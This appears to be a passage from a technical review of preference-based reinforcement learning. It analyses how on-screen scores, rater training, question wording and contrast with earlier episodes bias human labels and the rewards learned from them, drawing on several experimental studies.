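Partial return is a sum over steps, and so is regret when actions have predictable results. Let $u_t$ be what step $t$ adds to the rater's own judgement of a segment, and $d_t$ what it adds to the displayed number. Then

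$$\text{own difference}+L\times\text{displayed difference}=\sum_{A}(u_t+L\,d_t)-\sum_{B}(u_t+L\,d_t)$$

This has the form of the Bradley-Terry rule, with an estimated reward of $\hat r_t=u_t+L\,d_t$ for each step. A flexible enough reward model trained on enough varied clips will therefore learn the rater's own standard plus $L$ times the displayed quantity. With $L=2$, it gives segment A a total of $-3+2\times(-2)=-7$ and segment B a total of $0+2\times(-3)=-6$. The difference of −1 reproduces the 0.27 in the table.

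The model can fit these votes as well as any others, so the training loss can be low even when the displayed number has pulled the votes. More votes from the same screen only make the estimate of the mixture more precise.

A number unrelated to the behaviour does different damage, by making the votes less decisive. Suppose the display favours A or B by 1, with equal probability, and $L=2$. The regret-minded rater then chooses A 14% of the time on average, compared with 5% without a display. The votes still favour B, and the reward model can't learn to predict the random numbers from the clips because they match no pattern there.

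Some informative numbers don't fit the formula either. For example, the screen may show the whole episode's return beside a two-second clip, even though much of that return comes from steps outside the clip. The reward model can't reproduce the number from the clip, but it may learn to favour situations that are more common in high-scoring episodes.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving suspect votes less influence when training language models. They use a language model to estimate how likely each vote is to reflect a cognitive bias. A higher estimate lowers $\beta$, the multiplier on the reward difference in the logistic rule, so the vote affects training less. They tested this on simulated votes, by default with three for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. The resulting model chose biased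 answers less often than one trained without the adjustment.

That approach needs a way to tell which votes are biased. If raters see totals on screen for every vote and all the votes get the same smaller $\beta$, the learned reward still mixes the raters' own judgement and the displayed totals in the same proportions. The method could help if a detector found the votes in which the total overrode the rater's judgement, but the clips and the choice alone may not be enough to identify them.

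### When the displayed number is also the measure of success

In the van example, the display adds the return to the rater's standard. This changes votes but not the best route, because the rater's regret already comes from the hidden reward and agrees with the return on complete trips. The outcome is different when the rater wants something that the hidden reward leaves out.

Suppose the van can reach the goal in 8 moves by road or 6 across a lawn. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 50, as before. The hidden reward has no penalty for crossing the lawn, but the rater considers crossing it as bad as 3 extra moves.

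| Route | Hidden reward | Value to the rater | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 42 | 42 | 42 + 42$L$ |
| Lawn | 44 | 41 | 41 + 44$L$ |

Without a display, the learned reward is 1 higher for the road than for the lawn. When $L$ is above 0.5, it is higher for the lawn. An agent trained on these labels scores 44 instead of 42 on the hidden reward, so the experimenters record an improvement, although the rater would have preferred the road.

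The score keeps improving as $L$ grows. The display's share of the learned reward increases until the rater's own standard hardly affects the agent's choices. At the extreme, the rater always picks the segment with the larger displayed total, as a scripted teacher does, and could give the same labels without watching the clips.

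## What happens to preferences when return or regret is displayed?

The earlier van examples used an invented weight for the display. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the effect of real displays by showing some raters the partial return of each clip, others the regret, and a third group neither. A display can push people towards a rule they already follow or away from it, so the results have to be compared with the preferences people give without a display.

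### Which rule do people follow without a display?

To test whether people follow partial return or regret, Knox and colleagues collected labels on a delivery map of 10 by 10 cells. Scoring followed the earlier van example, in dollars, except that moving onto brick cost $2 and a roadblock cost another $1. Participants compared clips of up to three moves, and the researchers chose many pairs because partial return and regret favoured different clips. They discarded the labels of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 1,812 labels from 50 of the 143 participants.

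They then calculated each preference model's average loss on these labels, giving it the true reward function and fitting only the scale. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret described people's preferences better, but neither predicted individual labels well. The regret model typically gave the recorded label a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return.

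Pairs with the same difference in partial return make a sharper test, because the partial-return model predicts the same vote for all of them. Knox and colleagues had enough data for two such sets. In both, people tended to prefer the clip with the more favourable change, from start to end, in the best total still available to the van, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

They also fitted a separate weight to each of the three components of regret, which lowered the loss to 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward earned during the clip, the weights were 0.94 for the best total reward obtainable from the clip's end and 0.53 for the best total obtainable from its start. Under pure regret, all three weights would be equal in size, and under partial return, the last two would be zero. People therefore judged by something close to regret, but they adjusted for a good or bad starting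 position only about half as much as regret does.

With training sets of 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did. With 181 or more labels, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

### Putting the numbers on the screen

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same delivery task in their PRIVILEGED experiment, which tested whether an interface can bring people's labels closer to the preference model that an algorithm assumes, without changing what people want from the van. Everyone learned the reward function and practised driving. During practice, they saw a running score and an explanation of regret, which the researchers called "opportunity cost". The groups differed only in what appeared beside the clips they labelled.

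One group saw each segment's score and the items that made it up. For segment A in the earlier example, they would see −2, made up of −3 for the moves and +1 for the coin. The regret group saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves in the segment, and the difference between them. For segment A these would be 45, 42 and 3. The control group saw only the clips. All three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

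The partial-return group had 39 people, the regret group 43 and the control group 42, and each person labelled 35 to 50 pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues counted how many labels matched the choices of a noiseless rater, who always picks the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

| Displayed quantity | Labels that match it, control group | Labels that match it, display group |
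|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Partial return and regret imply different preferences for many pairs, and on those pairs a rater who goes by regret will disagree with partial return. The control group's 48.6% therefore doesn't mean that people were guessing.

Real raters make mistakes, so the researchers also ran a test based on the logistic rule. For every label, they calculated its probability under the target preference model, using the true reward. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best route, but it changes how consistent the model predicts raters will be. They tried 25 multipliers on each group's labels and kept the one that fitted best. Labels from both display groups had higher probabilities under the target model than the control group's labels. The difference was significant at p < 0.01 in a rank test,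 though the test treats the dozens of labels from one person as independent.

About a quarter of the labels in each display group did not match the displayed quantity. If raters had simply compared the two figures, almost all the labels would have matched, apart from ties.

### Did the groups judge comparable clips?

No two people in the PRIVILEGED experiment labelled the same pair, and the groups saw different kinds of pairs. The researchers collected labels in two stages, with different people in each, and the group sizes above count only the first stage. In every second-stage pair, one clip reached the destination or a sheep in fewer than three moves, while the other ran for three moves.

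| | Control | Partial return shown | Regret shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first + second stage | 42 + 8 | 39 + 25 | 43 + 22 |
| First-stage labels | 1,418 | 1,359 | 1,501 |
| Second-stage labels | 375 | 1,173 | 1,030 |
| Share from second stage | 21% | 46% | 41% |

A clip where the van reaches its destination can score about 50 points more than one where it doesn't, so some second-stage pairs are probably much easier to label than pairs that differ by a single coin. If raters agree with both rules on the easy pairs, the display groups would have had higher agreement even without numbers on the screen.

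Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't state whether the agreement figures pool both stages. They probably do, because the control dataset used for reward learning has 1,793 labels, which is the sum of the two stages. A worst-case calculation then limits how much the mix of pairs can explain. Suppose that the display had no effect and that every second-stage label agreed with partial return. For the control group to reach 48.6% overall, its agreement on the first stage must have been 35%. At those same rates, the partial-return group would have reached

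$$0.54\times 35\%+0.46\times 100\%\approx 65\%$$

The real figure was 75.3%. The same calculation for regret gives 67%, and the real figure was 75.8%. In the worst case, the mix of pairs could therefore account for more than half of each gain, but not all of it, as long as the pairs within each stage were about equally hard for every group.

The exclusion rule may also have favoured the display groups. As in the 2022 study, the researchers removed anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. A careless rater in the control group could easily make that mistake, but one who saw a score near −50 would probably avoid it and stay in the data. Careless raters who relied on the numbers would have raised the agreement figures. The effect could be large, because in 2022 the sheep check removed 35 of the 85 people who had passed the comprehension test. Nobody can check this for the later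 experiment, because the researchers lost the excluded data.

The control group probably shares most of its data with the dataset that Knox and colleagues had collected, since both have 50 people and about 1,800 labels from the same task. The control group's lean towards regret therefore shouldn't count as a second, independent finding.

### Help with the task, or a different task?

Everyone knew the reward function before they began to label, so the displays weren't their only source of information about it, but they could still have served as a reminder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a display only teaches people more about the reward function and doesn't move them towards a particular way of using it.

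The researchers accept that people may have learned something about the reward from the displays, but expect that it made little difference. They say the comprehension test had already removed people who didn't understand the reward. They also argue that better understanding would make labels fit both preference models, so one group's labels would have had the lowest loss under both. Instead, each display group's labels had the lowest loss under the model based on the quantity that group saw, either return or regret.

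The comprehension test is weak support for this. Its questions covered what happens when the van drives onto brick or into a roadblock, but not how much each costs, so people could pass without remembering that brick costs $2. The pattern of losses is better evidence, because a general improvement in knowledge can't easily explain why the two displays moved labels in different directions. But it doesn't rule out that each display helped more narrowly, by supplying the one quantity that its corresponding model uses.

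Displaying the figures probably helped raters more with regret than with return. They could easily add up the rewards for three moves, but it is hard to work out the best total still available from a cell, and Knox and colleagues had designed the task so that people would struggle to find the best move from most positions. Raters who already wanted to reward good decisions could do so more accurately when they could see the regret figures.

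The rise in agreement with partial return is harder to explain as the display helping people apply a standard they already had. People could have worked out the score themselves, and without a display they leaned towards regret. Plots of the labels also suggest that the display changed their standard, since the van's prospects clearly influenced the control group's choices but had much less influence on people who saw the score.

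The change in votes isn't enough to establish anchoring, since a demand effect or a shortcut could have the same effect. Every number on the screen was true, so the experiment can't show how often labelers would have followed a false or random one.

### Rewards learned from the labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether the displays led to better reward functions. They cut each group's data to 1,793 labels and split it at random into training sets of various sizes. They learned a reward function from each set and calculated the best driving policy for that function. They scored the policies by the hidden reward, scaled so that random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

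When the algorithm assumed partial return, labels from the group that saw partial return led to near-optimal driving more often than control labels did, except with the largest training set, where the two did equally well. Labels from the group that saw regret had a similar advantage when the algorithm assumed regret.

The mix of pairs is a bigger problem here than it was for the agreement figures. Knox and colleagues added second-stage pairs because, without them, the partial-return model always produced worse driving than random moves. Votes on equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but pairs in which one clip ends early help to reveal it. The group that saw partial return had more than twice the control group's share of these pairs, and randomly cutting the datasets to the same size would not have corrected this imbalance. Some of the improvement credited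 to the display may therefore come from the larger share of early-ending pairs.

### Training people to follow a rule

In their other experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept numbers off the labelling screen. They either trained people beforehand to follow a rule or changed the question. Within each of these experiments, every group judged the same pairs, which makes the comparisons cleaner, but each group had only nine or ten people.

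| Change | Target rule | Match in control group | Match after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same domain | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same domain | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new domain | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new domain | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
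| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The control groups' preferences again matched regret more often than partial return. They also matched regret more often than the control group's preferences had in the display experiment, possibly because both clips in a pair now started from the same cell. The value of the starting position then cancels out of the comparison, and people had given too little weight to that part of regret.

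In the TRAINED experiment, people in the partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on three paths with feedback. They then labelled six pairs however they liked. Next, the researchers told them to go by the score so far, took them through an example, and gave them feedback on six more pairs. After a warning not to choose a path because it might score well later, they labelled a last practice set of six. In the main task, they answered the question "which path has the highest score so far?" The regret group followed the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the best total still available.

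This training brought agreement to about 75% for both rules, almost the same level as the displays had. The match may be a coincidence, since the two experiments used different pairs. But the training result shows that instructions can shift labels substantially without a number on the screen, so an unexplained number might also work partly as an instruction.

Participants later rated how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, barely above the midpoint. Still, three quarters of the labels in the partial-return group matched the rule. Labels that fit a rule closely can therefore come from people who would judge differently on their own, and the reward model cannot distinguish these labels from ones that reflect people's own judgment.

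The researchers filtered out 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, and recruited replacements who labelled the same pairs. Learning to calculate regret may have taught people more about the task, or the regret group may have happened to include more careful people. Either would weaken the case that the rule itself caused the gain from 68.8% to 75.4%.

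Labels that agreed better with the assumed preference model didn't always produce a better reward function. Training in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than no training. But labels from the partial-return group did poorly when the algorithm assumed partial return, even though they fitted that model much better than the control group's labels did. The researchers suspected that the dataset had too few informative pairs with early endings, so they added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, and used a script to label them by partial return. Results improved for every group. Even when people follow the assumed rule closely, their labels can leave the reward undetermined if the dataset lacks informative pairs.

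The researchers next tested whether the training carries over to a task with different rewards. People learned a rule on the delivery task, then learned a second game in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Each move in this game loses 5 points, or 15 in an asteroid field, and each gold nugget earns 3. In the new game, 86.3% of the labels from people trained in partial return matched that rule. Those trained in regret gave labels that matched regret no more often than the control group's did.

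Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the regret group's result to fatigue. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0). They agreed with the rule they were taught, though, with an average rating of 6.6 against 4.8. They also had less room to improve, because 72.9% of the control group's labels already matched regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but they haven't tested this.

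Both kinds of training still led to near-optimal behaviour in the space game more often than no training did. Regret training did not measurably shift the labels towards the rule, so closer agreement with the rule can't explain its improvement, which could easily be chance with ten people per group.

### Changing only the question

The QUESTION experiment changed only the wording of the preference question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had picked the last two by ranked-choice vote among themselves. One rejected wording, about which path would be better if the task ended there, describes partial return more exactly than the one they chose.

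Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, about half the gain from training. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect on agreement with regret, possibly because people already judge the decisions when they say which path they prefer. The plots showed that the van's prospects still influenced the labels in all three groups, even among people asked about immediate outcomes.

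In this experiment, 33 of the 60 participants failed the checks. The researchers stopped at nine people per group because they couldn't find a tenth suitable person for the regret group before the participant pool might have changed. Even so, when the algorithm assumed the matching model, both questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral one did.

In a last experiment, the researchers added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Regret judges the decision to enter, while a third quantity, the *change in expected return*, judges how things turned out:

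$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma)=\text{partial return}(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

When outcomes don't depend on chance, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. Tunnels add chance, so a foolish gamble that happens to end beside the destination has both a high change in expected return and a high regret.

The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the van had ended up. Another group got the decision-making question again, and a control group got the neutral one. Neither special question significantly shifted labels towards its target. But the "start with" question significantly improved the fit of the *regret* model, which the researchers hadn't intended. Labels from the decision-making question agreed with regret slightly less than labels from the neutral question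 did. Even people who study preference models evidently can't predict a question's effect on labels from its wording, so anyone who changes the question on a labelling screen needs to test the new one.

### A return shown as a tiebreaker

Researchers who aren't studying displays sometimes show raters a return simply to make labelling easier. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start from a rough reward that a designer writes in advance and use preference labels to learn a correction. Most of their experiments use scripted teachers, but in one experiment five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window.

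The volunteers saw two segments animated side by side, each with its cumulative reward above it. The researchers call this reward a "soft reference". The volunteers chose a segment with the left or right arrow key. They could record a tie with the space bar, but the researchers asked them to avoid ties. The limit was 400 comparisons, with 20 after every 10,000 training steps for the first 200,000 steps. With these labels, the new method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm it builds on.

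The displayed totals apparently came from the task's true reward, which makes them leakage. A team without a written version of that reward could have shown only the designer's rough reward, which in this experiment measured how close the robot's hand was to the object.

Cao and colleagues argue that the totals didn't turn their volunteers into scripted teachers. They show an example in which the segment with the higher return looks worse, and report that in comparisons like it, most labellers preferred the segment with the lower return. A movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. If that explains their choices, the volunteers were willing to overrule the number when they saw a clear reason to.

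That is useful evidence against blind copying, but Cao and colleagues don't say how many such comparisons there were or how many labellers "most" means. The evidence also covers only cases in which a rater has a strong opinion, whereas they intended the totals for cases in which a volunteer couldn't tell which segment was better. In the weighting model described earlier, a rater who sees almost no difference between the segments will lean toward the one the display favours, even if the display has little weight. Asking people to avoid ties makes this more likely, because it takes away the answer they would otherwise have given.

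Ambiguous pairs may also have been common, since all 400 comparisons came from early in training, the stage at which Metcalf and colleagues' crowds had often called clips equal. A volunteer who falls back on the total for such pairs gives the same label as a scripted teacher would.

A few such labels could affect the result. In a separate test with a scripted teacher, Cao and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels while a simulated robot learned to press a button. With 10% of labels flipped, their method succeeded 98.8% of the time when it started from a simple hand-written reward, and an existing method succeeded 16% of the time. With 15% flipped, the success rates fell to 46% and 2.3%. If totals on the screen bring even one label in twenty into line with the hidden reward, they could make human feedback look considerably more effective than it would without them.

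This doesn't undermine the comparison with PEBBLE, provided that the volunteers saw totals for both methods. But the study doesn't show how well either method would have done with ordinary human labels. That would require a group of volunteers who labelled the same segments with no totals on the screen, and Cao and colleagues report none.

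## Do earlier episodes shift the rating of the next one?

Even when the totals are off the screen, raters can compare a clip to the one they watched before it. Ordinary play may look worse after an easy win than after a string of mistakes. Toker and colleagues found this contrast effect in scores for customer reviews. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for one in ratings of reinforcement-learning agents.

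### A weak or a strong agent first

Ramesh and colleagues ran six randomised trials with 900 crowd workers, 150 in each. Every worker watched two recordings of an agent playing an Atari game and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). Each recording showed one complete game. The researchers hid the score in all but one trial and gave no rating guidelines.

The target recording showed a moderate agent, which scored about half the highest score that agents of its type achieve. One group first watched a weak agent that scored 10% of that maximum, and another first watched a strong agent that scored the maximum. A control group watched two recordings of moderate play, and its ratings of the first one served as the standard. The researchers dropped workers who got the comprehension questions wrong, which left 99 to 115 people per trial.

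| Trial | People: weak first / control / strong first | Higher than control after weak agent | Lower than control after strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32 / 38 / 34 | 66% (p < 0.005) | 66% (p < 0.005) |
| Beam Rider | 41 / 34 / 40 | 67% (p < 0.01) | 63% (p < 0.0001) |
| Breakout | 31 / 36 / 32 | 69% (p < 0.001) | 64% (p < 0.01) |
| Pong, target from 60% of training | 38 / 40 / 34 | 63% (p < 0.01) | 64% (p < 0.01) |
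| Pong, target from 80% of training | 39 / 39 / 37 | 56% (p = 0.054) | 55% (p = 0.063) |
| Pong, score visible | 41 / 37 / 35 | 73% (p < 0.0001) | 55% (p = 0.069) |

Each percentage, calculated from the published test statistics, is the chance that a random person from the group rated the target higher (or lower) than a random control rater did. Ties count as half, so 50% means no effect. The target in the first Pong trial came from 40% of the way through training.

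In all three games, people rated moderate play higher after a weak agent's play and lower after a strong agent's. A test across the three groups gave p < 0.0001 for each game. The p-values reported for single comparisons are less reliable, because most are smaller than the test statistics and group sizes imply. A standard two-sided calculation gives p-values between about 0.007 and 0.05 for the six comparisons in the first three rows.

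The control ratings also come from the first recording people saw, while the two experimental groups' ratings come from the second. People might become stricter or more generous after one rating, whatever they had watched. But that can't explain why the experimental groups' ratings moved in opposite directions, because both groups rated the target second.

Ramesh and colleagues treat the control ratings as the ground truth and the shifts as errors. But a control rater who had never seen a trained agent play Pong had little basis for deciding what "average" play was. Someone who has just watched excellent play knows more about what is possible, and may have good reason to give a lower rating. The trials show that earlier episodes affect ratings, but they don't show which ratings are wrong.

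The effect was weaker late in training, when the test across groups found no reliable difference (p = 0.24). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the target had become almost as good as the strong agent. This could explain why the strong agent stopped lowering ratings, but the weak agent should then have made the target look even better. In Breakout, raters scored the strong agent only 0.44 points above the moderate one (4.50 against 4.06), yet the strong agent still lowered the target's ratings. The rating scale stops at 5, which may have left too little room for the weak agent to raise ratings of good play. The researchers also say the null result could come from how they measured the effect.

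### The same recordings with the score visible

Ramesh and colleagues noticed that people relied on the game score when they could see it, so they repeated the Pong trial with the score on the screen. Watching the weak agent first still raised ratings of the target. The effect of the strong agent is uncertain because the published p-value is 0.069 but the test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.5.

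Earlier play therefore influenced ratings even when raters had an objective score. A rater who knows how many points the agent won still has to decide how many points deserve a 3, and can compare the score with the previous one as easily as one style of play with another.

The trials don't show whether showing the score made the effect smaller. The researchers randomised which recording came first, but they tested hidden and visible scores in separate trials. Between trials, the effect of the strong agent fell from 66% to 55% and the effect of the weak agent rose from 66% to 73%. With groups this small, either change could easily be due to chance.

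### From a shifted rating to a damaged agent

To estimate the harm to training, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer who becomes harder to please as the agent improves. They multiplied the game's own reward, $R_e$, by a factor $L$:

$$R_h(s_t,a_t)=L(C_t)\times R_e(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the agent's best episode score so far. The factor starts at 1 and falls as the best score rises, either linearly or exponentially. The simulated trainer updates it either once (halfway through training), every 2 million steps, or whenever the agent sets a new record. Pong also has penalties, which grow as the agent improves. The table gives the average game score over the last million of 10 million training steps.

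| Schedule | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Linear, once halfway | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Exponential, once halfway | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Linear, every 2 million steps | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Exponential, every 2 million steps | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Linear, every new record | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
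| Exponential, every new record | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that agents learn worse when the feedback changes more often or more steeply. The Breakout scores fit this well, falling from 24.2 to 0.3 under the harshest schedule. The other games fit less well. With exponential damping, Beam Rider scores were higher when the factor changed more often. In Pong and Space Invaders, linear damping at every new record did more harm than exponential damping. The mildest schedule beat undamped rewards in all four games. The researchers don't report how many runs each figure is based on, so some of these differences may be noise.

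The factor probably does harm by disrupting learning, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The simulated agents used an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which one part (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) predicts future reward. An action becomes more likely when its result is better than predicted. If rewards suddenly shrink, the critic's predictions are too high, and good actions give worse results than predicted until it adjusts. If the factor approaches zero, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Ramesh and colleagues don't give the rates of decay, so the relative importance of these two problems is unclear.

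The rule also goes well beyond what the human trials found. Human ratings rose after a weak agent and fell after a strong one, whereas the factor never rises again once it has fallen. The trials tested how one preceding game affected one overall rating, but in the simulation the best game so far affects the reward for every action.

The trials also can't show whether raters subtract a fixed amount from their ratings after seeing a strong agent or scale them down. Subtracting one point from every rating keeps the same margin between good and bad play, while multiplying every rating by 0.1 leaves hardly any margin. To tell which happened, the researchers would have needed at least two targets of different quality, but each trial had only moderate ones. The Breakout collapse shows that an actor-critic agent can learn very badly from shrinking rewards, but it doesn't measure how much contrast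 effects in people's ratings harm learning.

### Drift as information about improvement

A trainer who praises an action early and criticises it later may be giving the learner useful information. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The workers gave feedback after each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

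In both of the first two episodes, the dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, the dog took the alright route in every group. On average, people praised its first step after bad episodes, when it was an improvement (mean feedback of 9.8), but punished the same step after alright episodes (−18.3) and good ones (−10.8).

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

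$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect under its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first and then follows that policy. Regret compares an action with the best possible one, while advantage compares it with what the agent usually does. Suppose the delivery van can leave a junction by three routes:

| Route | Total reward | Advantage if the van usually goes the slow way | Advantage if it usually goes the fast way |
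|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38 | 0 | −6 |
| Middle | 42 | +4 | −2 |
| Fast | 44 | +6 | 0 |

Feedback on the middle route changes from +4 to −2 as the van improves, but feedback on the fast route stays 2 higher. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, a learning algorithm that uses feedback to adjust the policy directly instead of adding it up as reward. They show that it converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. A rising standard therefore does no harm in COACH if it lowers the feedback on every available action equally. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

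The dog experiment doesn't fit the formula exactly. Taking the alright route after two alright episodes has an advantage of zero, but it received the harshest average feedback. The difference from the "good" group was not reliable, however. People probably compared the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy. In two experiments with another virtual animal, Ho, Austerweil and colleagues (2015) found that people used rewards and punishments to comment on actions, not as quantities for the learner to maximise.

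Contrast with the earlier episode and comments on improvement would shift ratings in the same direction, so either could explain Ramesh and colleagues' results. Their raters were judging recordings and had no learner to teach, which favours contrast, but some may have assumed they were watching one agent get better or worse. Neither study tried telling raters that the two recordings came from unrelated agents. This would help distinguish the explanations, because a contrast effect should remain even when raters have no improvement to comment on.

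### Showing trainers the agent's history

Raters in these experiments had to remember the earlier episodes, but Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) showed the agent's history on the screen in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. In TAMER, a person presses one key to approve of an action and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the key presses and picks the action with the highest predicted approval.

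The participants spent up to a week training agents to play Tetris. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of the number of lines the agent had cleared in each game so far, and 19 saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, which fell when they gave feedback on unfamiliar positions.

| | Game only | Past performance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, compared with game only | – | 220% more | 128% more |
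| Feedback, compared with game only | – | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in final performance compared with the game-only group were not (p = 0.27 and 0.24). Li and colleagues summarize this with the management saying "you get what you measure". People who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider range of positions, including many that probably taught the agent little. A longer account of the same experiment, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), adds a simulation in which a trainer's poor feedback lowers the displayed uncertainty without improving the agent's performance.

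A performance graph can therefore change how much feedback people give and where they give it. Li and colleagues didn't test whether people judged the same move more harshly after a run of good games, so we can't tell from the study whether a visible history strengthens or weakens contrast. People can also infer something about what the experimenters care about from the graph, as they can from a torque reading.

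### Newer evidence on drifting standards

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed feedback from 50 people who had rated agents continuously for five or ten minutes per task in three visual games. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen think that people reward exploration early on and later expect results. Their plots show that the ratings were inconsistent, but not whether they rose or fell over time, so lapses of attention could also explain some of the inconsistency.

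To reduce the effect of drifting standards, Ji and Chen compared only ratings given close together. They took ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turned them into 45 pairwise preferences, counting small differences as ties. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored best on cognitive tests, the resulting agents beat agents trained on the raw ratings in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game. Agents also did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports the idea that standards drift. But the limit protects only against slow drift, since contrast with what happened two seconds earlier can still affect a rating within the window.

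In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use a rating scale that starts with several grades of poor behaviour and merges them into one as better behaviour appears. They tested this changing scale only with simulated ratings. In a separate study, eight people rated fixed sets of clips and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign of preferences that the hidden reward doesn't capture, but the order of the clips could have contributed.

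None of these newer studies randomised which episode came first, so the trials by Ramesh and colleagues remain the most direct evidence for agents. Studies of other material suggest that ratings shift in similar ways. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. New ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but an unchanged idea that appeared in both waves rose by 0.44. Without the repeated idea, the newer ideas would have seemed better than the earlier ones. Repeating a clip could reveal the same kind of drift in ratings of an agent.

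### What pairwise comparison removes and what it leaves

Suppose a rater would give two clips a 4 and a 3, but watching a brilliant episode first lowers both ratings by one point, to 3 and 2. The rater still prefers the first clip, because a shift shared by both clips cancels out when they are compared. The same is true of the effect of displaying the same number with both clips. If the earlier episode instead multiplies both ratings by the same positive number, their order stays the same, but the gap between them changes and the choice may become less decisive.

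An earlier episode can also change what the rater looks for. Someone who has just seen the van hit a sheep may give more weight to safety in the next pair, and the extra weight doesn't cancel out when the two clips differ in safety. Clips within a pair can influence each other too, especially if they play one after the other. In language-model data, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that human annotators slightly favoured the response they saw later, by 5.1%.

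Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order of the pairs and the order of the clips within each pair. This prevents order from consistently favouring one kind of clip, although order still adds noise. Randomisation is harder during live training because the agent's best clips don't exist yet when labelling begins. Researchers can mix in old clips later, but some labels then go to behaviour the agent no longer produces.

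Comparisons also lose information. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a rater who sees two bad clips can call them equal but can't say that both are bad. Kaufmann and colleagues note that episodes are difficult to compare when they start from different conditions or involve different tasks. Comparing can also be slower. Participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences. People still contradict themselves when they compare. In *FARPLS* (2024), people who compared robot movements with an ordinary interface had an average consistency score of 0.79, against 0.89 for people whose interface included labelling aids.

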